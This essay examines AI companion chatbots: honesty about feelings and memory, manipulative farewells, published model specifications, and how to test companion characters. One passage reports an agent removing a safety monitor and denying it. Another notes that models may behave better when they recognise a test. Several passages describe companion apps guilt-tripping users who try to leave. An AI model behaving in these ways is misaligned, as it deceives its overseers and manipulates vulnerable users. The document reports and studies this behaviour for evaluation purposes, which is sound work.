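Sony could have said without dispute that Aibo felt nothing, although its advertising claimed the opposite. Even the leading AI companies disagree about whether the same is true of language models. Business Standard reported in October 2026 that Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its Claude models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's work on AI, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer.

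Suleyman also calls protecting the welfare of models "very dangerous", according to a TechSpot report from December. He thinks models will be very hard to control if they learn in training that their welfare matters. This argument is about consequences, so it could be right even if models had feelings.

This disagreement means that the kind of disclosure that worked best with robots may not carry over to chatbots. Children in Amsterdam changed their minds about a robot when an adult told them, correctly, that it had no emotions or self-consciousness. A company that shares Anthropic's uncertainty can't honestly let its chatbot say the same about itself, or say "I love you", as though either were settled. New York's required statement that a companion cannot feel human emotion is easier to defend than a denial of all feeling, but few users will notice the difference.

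Users can't determine whether a model is conscious by talking to it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a warm version raised people's belief that AI really is conscious by about 5 points out of 100. The researchers had changed only the model's manner, which is no reason to think it had become more conscious. A company that makes its chatbot warmer to please customers may therefore also change what they believe about its moral status.

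Many claims a companion might make are false whether or not it has feelings. A chatbot has no office, so its claim to have had a hard day at one is false. A chatbot that was not running between messages did not spend the night missing the user. If a user asks whether it loves them, a chatbot could truthfully say that the people who build such models disagree about whether the models feel anything, and that its affectionate tone is not evidence either way. A trial could test whether lonely users find that answer kinder or more unsettling than a flat denial.

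## How should a companion's character be specified and tested?

A character specification is a written statement of how a companion should behave, which its maker uses to build and judge it. When Heather asked Moxie about keeping it on her shelf, its language model generated a reply promising conversations that could never happen. That reply would have satisfied the instruction "Be warm and supportive" but broken the rule "Never promise to be available after the service ends." A tester could check that rule by asking Heather's question 50 times in different words.

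Evidence from robots and chatbots supports six requirements that a tester could check this way, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Requirement | What supports it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claim no body, past or ability that the companion lacks, and treat its feelings as unsettled | Children changed their minds when an adult told them what a robot lacked, and stayed nearly as close to it | Trials for the effect, argument for the duty |
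| Accept a goodbye the first time | Pressure keeps people talking, but nobody has measured lasting harm | Experiments for the effect, argument for the duty |
| Support contact with other people | Blocking AI assistants slightly increased meetings in person | Argument, with indirect support from one trial |
| Take extra care with children and confused users | Children copied robots' wrong answers; a resident risked a fall to fetch milk for a robot pet | One experiment and several cases |
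| Keep the same character across updates | Users' reactions to changes in Replika and ChatGPT | Cases |
| End on a date that users know in advance | Moxie's closure | Cases and argument |

A requirement can be worth adopting even when the evidence for it is weak, if it has few downsides and guards against serious harm. One example is telling families when a service will end. Encouraging users to see other people is less obviously safe, because someone with nobody to call may find the suggestion hurtful.

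### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

A company can build a companion app on a larger developer's general-purpose model, and the developer's rules then affect the companion too. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models. Anthropic uses it in training and calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude. It applies to the general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

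OpenAI relies more on ranked rules. Its *Model Spec* (2025) gave every instruction a level of authority. Root rules came first, and nobody outside OpenAI could override them. Next came rules that OpenAI could vary between products, then the app developer's instructions, then the user's, and finally guidelines that applied only if there was no sign that someone wanted something else. The developer of a companion app could therefore change the model's name, humour and tone, but could not override a root rule.

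OpenAI replaced that edition on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces guidance organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

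The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged, but was sorry that OpenAI had removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI had described the change as retiring style guidance, and he replied that loving humanity is not a style. His objection is reasonable for companions, since kindness is much of what their users want. But a tester could hardly judge whether a single reply follows "love humanity", so a companion's maker would have needed more precise rules anyway.

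Neither company presents its document as proof of how its models behave. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that it said the same a year later. A week before the new edition, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so, so a rule requiring honesty evidently doesn't guarantee honest behavior.

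### Feelings, abilities and being an AI

Anthropic allows app makers to give Claude another name and personality, but Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, "even while playing a non-Claude AI persona" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*). The word "sincerely" allows role-play. If a user asks Claude to play a ship's captain and then asks the captain how long he has been at sea, Claude can answer in character, but if she stops the game to ask whether a person is typing, Claude must tell her it is an AI.

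Most users already know that their companion is a machine, so a specification also needs to rule out smaller falsehoods than a claim to be human. It should list the kinds of claim a companion may not make outside a story, including claims about its body, its childhood, and what it did between messages.

A companion's specification should include a separate rule for what it claims to remember. In 2025 OpenAI noted that a ChatGPT conversation can grow too long for the model to process, so older parts drop out, and that the user may not know which parts the model can still access. The claim "I remember everything you've told me" may then be false even though the whole conversation is still on the user's screen. A tester can check for this by mentioning a sister's name, adding enough text that the model loses access to the name, and then asking for it. The companion passes if it says it can't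 find the name and fails if it guesses.

Users may also want to know what the company has told the companion to do. Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, a model would normally keep the text of an app maker's instructions private, partly to protect business information, and would neither confirm nor deny that confidential instructions existed. But a woman who asked her companion whether it had been told to keep her talking would get a refusal, which is a poor answer from something sold as a friend. Companion makers could solve this by publishing any instructions about retaining users, selling to them, or reporting what they say.

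### Goodbyes and other people

When a user says goodbye, a companion should give a short farewell and stop. It should not ask a new question, hint that it has something exciting to reveal, or suggest that it will be lonely.

A rule against prolonging conversations needs an exception for a goodbye that may be a sign of suicide, which a companion must not accept cheerfully. In 2025, OpenAI told its models never to change or quit a conversation about mental health, and to offer crisis resources when appropriate.

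Mowshowitz complains that many examples in the new Model Spec have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. A companion's specification would benefit from a harder example, such as a user who writes, "Goodnight, you're the only one who ever listens." She is leaving, and a long reply about the value of friendship would keep her there. But her remark is worrying, and if the companion only said goodnight, it would seem to agree with her. It could reasonably wish her goodnight, tell her she deserves more people who listen, and return to the subject when she next writes.

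The 2025 Model Spec addressed companionship in a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties". It required the model to support the user's connection to the wider world, and banned any relationship that undermined the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human contact. In one example, a user confesses romantic feelings for the model. The approved reply is warm and says that such feelings are all right if they don't make the user withdraw from real life. The rejected reply returns the feelings and adds, "I see you like they never could."

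OpenAI's approved reply avoids saying whether the model loves the user back. This keeps the reply honest, but a user who wanted an answer would probably ask again, so the specification should also cover how the model responds the second time.

Anthropic takes a similar position on reliance. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Anthropic also wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it adds something to their lives.

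These are sensible rules, but nobody has shown that a companion's encouragement leads anyone to call a friend. A cautious version would require the companion to show interest in plans the user mentions, never disparage the user's friends, and suggest contacting someone when it fits naturally into the conversation. Repeating the suggestion in every reply would irritate people and soon lose any effect.

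Companies also have a financial reason to keep people talking. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) sets out an intention to optimise for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the service that doesn't benefit them. A companion maker could turn that into a rule for its staff, such as never choosing between two versions of a character by how long each keeps people talking.

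### Children and confused users

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wrote its main document for a toy that talks to a five-year-old, so a toy maker would have to write most of its own rules. Anthropic requires users of its own app to be adults, but tells Claude to use judgement if there are signs that a user is a child. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* adds principles for users under 18. When a conversation with them becomes risky, the model should apply stronger guardrails and encourage them to find trusted support offline.

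Those rules should cover influence as well as forbidden subjects. If a child changes a correct answer to match the toy's, the toy could ask how the child worked out the answer before giving its own view again. The toy should also tell the child, in simple words, that it passes some things on to parents. It should not make up sentences in a parent's voice. OpenAI's 2025 rule on speech limited a model to a preset voice that the user or developer had selected. This would not necessarily stop a toy from imitating a parent, because a toy company might select the parent's voice.

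OpenAI gave detailed examples in 2025 of how a model should respond to an adult with a delusion. If someone writes that newscasters can read his thoughts, the model should take the experience seriously without agreeing, suggest that the match may be a coincidence, and ask whether the newscasters ever didn't mention what he was thinking. If he is distressed, the model should suggest talking to a clinician or someone he trusts. A model fails if it agrees and speculates about hidden microphones.

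A companion shouldn't ask someone with advanced dementia for counterexamples, because she may not be able to follow the reasoning and could feel she was failing a test. A short, true answer to her immediate worry would suit her better. A company that sells the same companion to care homes and the general public therefore needs separate examples for each, and a way for staff to tell the companion which to follow.

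### Updates and endings

A company can keep a companion's character fairly stable while replacing its underlying model if it has written down what should stay the same. This might include how the companion greets people, its sense of humour, how often it disagrees, and what it remembers. Before an update, the company could run the same conversations through the old and new versions and ask people who know the companion to pick out the new one. If they can easily tell, users will notice the change too.

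Some updates have to change the character because the old one was unsafe. If such an update removes a feature, the companion should explain that the company made the change. When Replika's companions replied "let's change the subject," users had to guess whether their companion had rejected them. The specification should also require notice before a change and a stated period when users can still use the old version, unless that version is dangerous.

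Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that no major companion platform had designed an ending for its users. Anthropic and OpenAI do discuss the end of a model, but their policies concern what a company owes a model and how people keep control of it. They don't prepare a user to lose a model they have talked to every evening for a year. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights (the numbers that define a model) of models it has released, and to interviewing a model about its preferences before retiring it. OpenAI's October 2026 edition requires its models to support attempts to shut them down.

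People who use companions often write about losing them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues read 500 randomly chosen posts, and one in ten described the loss or end of a companion. The share of all users who have experienced this could be much lower.

The researchers drew up four principles for a better ending and illustrated them with prototypes. One is a cloud with little humanlike personality and a limited lifespan that the user knows from the start. In the others, the companion helps the user work on personal goals, clearly labels role play as fiction, and leaves the user with skills for human relationships. A known lifespan should prevent the uncertainty that troubled many Replika users. But someone who wants a companion for years would choose another product, so this design suits a coach or language tutor better than a friend.

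A less radical specification would require a closing date, an honest answer to any question about what happens afterwards, a way for users to save their conversations, and a farewell that doesn't ask them to rescue the companion by paying. Long before any closure, testers can put an invented closing date into the companion's instructions and ask it about the future, as Heather asked Moxie.

### Tests that already exist

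Researchers have built several tests of the behaviour these requirements describe. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues had one language model play a user while another replied, and counted instances of 14 humanlike behaviours in the replies, such as expressing empathy or claiming a personal history. All the models they tested behaved similarly, often building a relationship with the user and referring to themselves as "I". Most of the 14 behaviours first appeared after several exchanges, so a test that stops after one reply would miss them.

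The researchers also had 1,101 people talk to a model, and confirmed that the behaviours they were counting predicted how humanlike people found it. Many chatbot tests lack this check. The result doesn't show that humanlike behaviour is harmful, and a companion's maker would want some of the behaviours, such as empathy.

INTIMA, a companionship benchmark by Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, Giada Pistilli and Yacine Jernite (2025), has 368 prompts covering 31 behaviours that people show towards companions, such as confiding in them or naming them. The researchers labelled each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or doing neither. Reinforcing replies were much more common in all four models. However, INTIMA tests only single replies, and a high reinforcement score is hard to interpret because it can reflect both a friendly manner and an attempt to keep the user from leaving.

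A companion's response to a goodbye is relatively easy to judge. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and two colleagues, examined 1,200 farewells from six popular apps. Roughly four in ten received a manipulative reply, such as an appeal to guilt, a hint about what the user would miss, or a description of the companion grabbing the user's arm. One of the six, a wellness app called Flourish, used none of these tactics, so an app can evidently do without them.

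De Freitas and his colleagues then tested such replies on about 3,300 American adults. The most effective replies drew up to 14 times as many further messages as a neutral farewell. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, while enjoyment did not. A company that measures only time spent would count a reply as successful even if it kept users talking by making them angry.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses the company's own benchmark for emotional reliance to compare the version of GPT-5 from 15 August 2025 with an update of 3 October, which OpenAI developed with help from more than 170 mental health experts. The share of replies that met the company's standard rose from about 50 percent to about 97 percent. The test conversations were deliberately difficult, so the old version would have failed less often with ordinary users. The new score probably overstates the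 model's performance, because OpenAI wrote the standard, trained the model to meet it and marked the results.

Developers have since replaced all the models in these studies, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The methods are still useful, and a companion maker could combine them by running the cheap tests first and the expensive ones only if the character passes.

### Scripted conversations

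The easiest test to run is a set of conversations that testers write in advance, with several for each requirement. Suppose a company is choosing between two personas for the same model. Testers run 200 goodbyes with each persona and mark a reply as pressure if it asks a new question, appeals to guilt or hints that the user will miss something. In this invented example, persona A pressures the user in 24 goodbyes and persona B in 8.

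The rates are 12 percent and 4 percent, a difference of 8 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 200 + 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.027

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of about 5 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval is about 3 to 13 points, and persona B is very probably better. A user who says goodbye once a day would face pressure three or four times a month from persona A and about once a month from persona B.

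This calculation assumes that the 200 goodbyes are independent. Suppose instead that each persona faced 20 invented users of its own, who each said goodbye ten times. Some invented users will provoke more pressure than others, so ten goodbyes from one of them contain less information than ten from different people. The usual correction multiplies the margin by

√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of goodbyes per user and ρ measures how similar one user's results are. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the margin grows from 5 points to nearly 9, and the interval runs from about −1 to 17. The company could no longer be confident that the personas differ. Using more invented users would help, as would giving both personas the same ones.

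The marking can go wrong too. Testers often use a language model to mark replies because it is faster than people. If the model wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless farewells, it will produce about six false alarms in 200, which would account for most of persona B's eight failures. People should therefore read all 32 flagged replies, and a sample of the others to find failures the model missed.

Two hundred conversations are also far too few to detect rare but serious failures, such as a toy discussing sex with a child. If a test finds no failures in n conversations, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n (at 95 percent confidence), which is 1.5 percent for 200 conversations. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure, and they would have to resemble what children really say.

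Even a perfect count of pressured goodbyes doesn't measure harm over months. Some users will laugh at a guilt-tripping companion and close the app. Others might get on so well with the polite persona B that they talk to it for three hours every evening and stop seeing their friends. In that case, the rejected persona would have done less harm, partly because users found it annoying and spent less time with it.

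### Simulated relationships

A second test looks for behaviour that takes time to appear. A language model plays a user over perhaps a hundred dated sessions, and the companion keeps whatever memory it would have in the real product. The testers install an update halfway through. During the test, the user makes a friend, has a row with her sister, goes on holiday without writing, and tells the companion in the last month that she plans to stop using it.

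They can then check whether the companion's behaviour drifts. For example, it might accept goodbyes politely in the first week but object to them by the tenth, once its memory is full of affectionate messages. They can also check whether it welcomes the new friend or treats her as a rival. Running the same story with several kinds of user, including one who flatters the companion and one who is often confused, would show which kind it handles worst.

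A simulated user can't become lonely or lose sleep, so tests with simulated users measure only how the companion behaves. The model playing the user may also be more patient and articulate than most people, or may go along with whatever the companion suggests.

The companion's model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. In its October 2026 edition, OpenAI tells models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation or an evaluation, apparently with a related problem in mind. Testers can look for a difference in behaviour by comparing simulated conversations with real ones that users have agreed to share. If the companion pressures 4 percent of invented users and 12 percent of real ones, the simulation is a poor guide to how it treats real users.

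### A trial with the persona removed

The 2025 Model Spec bans relationships that undermine a user's desire for human contact. The rule concerns the effect on the user, so a company can't show compliance by examining the companion's replies. It needs a trial, and a good model is the Australian trial of Paro, which used the robot seal with its robotic features disabled as a comparison.

Researchers would randomly assign volunteers to one of three groups for six months. The first would get the companion. The second would get the same language model with the same memory, hours of access and safety rules, but no persona. The third would get no companion until the trial was over. Comparing the first two groups would show what the character adds, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of having a fluent machine to talk to at any hour.

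Removing a persona is harder than switching off a robot seal's motors, because a model with no instructions about its character still has a manner it acquired in training. The developer's ordinary assistant would be a fairer comparison than an unusually cold version, which might make the companion look good only by contrast. Some volunteers given the assistant will ask it to play a friend. The researchers should allow this and record it, since people outside the trial can do the same.

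The researchers also need to choose their main outcomes in advance. Khan and Blagrove cite a review of 71 works on machine companionship that found more than 50 measured variables. With that many to choose from, a company could nearly always find one that had improved. Time spent with other people, loneliness and sleep would be good choices because they are close to the definition of dependence, but hours of use would not.

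Attachment needs a separate measure. Khan and Blagrove point out that tiredness and being alone are among the conditions that make people seek security, so attachment is better studied in a user who is upset at three in the morning than in one who is chatting over lunch. Each week the researchers could ask participants whom they last turned to when they felt bad at night. If a growing share named the companion, that would suggest attachment, but it would suggest dependence only if those participants were also contacting other people less.

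Such a trial has to be large. Blocking AI assistants for two weeks changed loneliness by about 0.10 standard deviations, and a companion's persona may well have no bigger effect. The number of people needed in each group, for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size d, is roughly

n = 16 ÷ d²

A trial to detect an effect of d = 0.10 would need 1,600 people in each group, or nearly 2,300 if 30 percent drop out. A small start-up could not pay for this, but a company with millions of users could, and it might only need to offer new users a place in the trial when they sign up.

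Even 1,600 people per group may be too few to reveal a severe harm that affects one user in 1,000, because the researchers would expect only one or two cases. The trial would also exclude people in crisis, who are among those who matter most, because an ethics board is unlikely to let researchers assign them a companion at random. A company would still have to watch for serious harm after release, give users an easy way to report it, and decide before release what would make it withdraw the character.

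Some participants will be fond of the companion by the time the trial ends, so researchers should tell them the end date on the first day. Researchers could also use the ending to test a planned farewell, since the requirement about endings currently has the least evidence.
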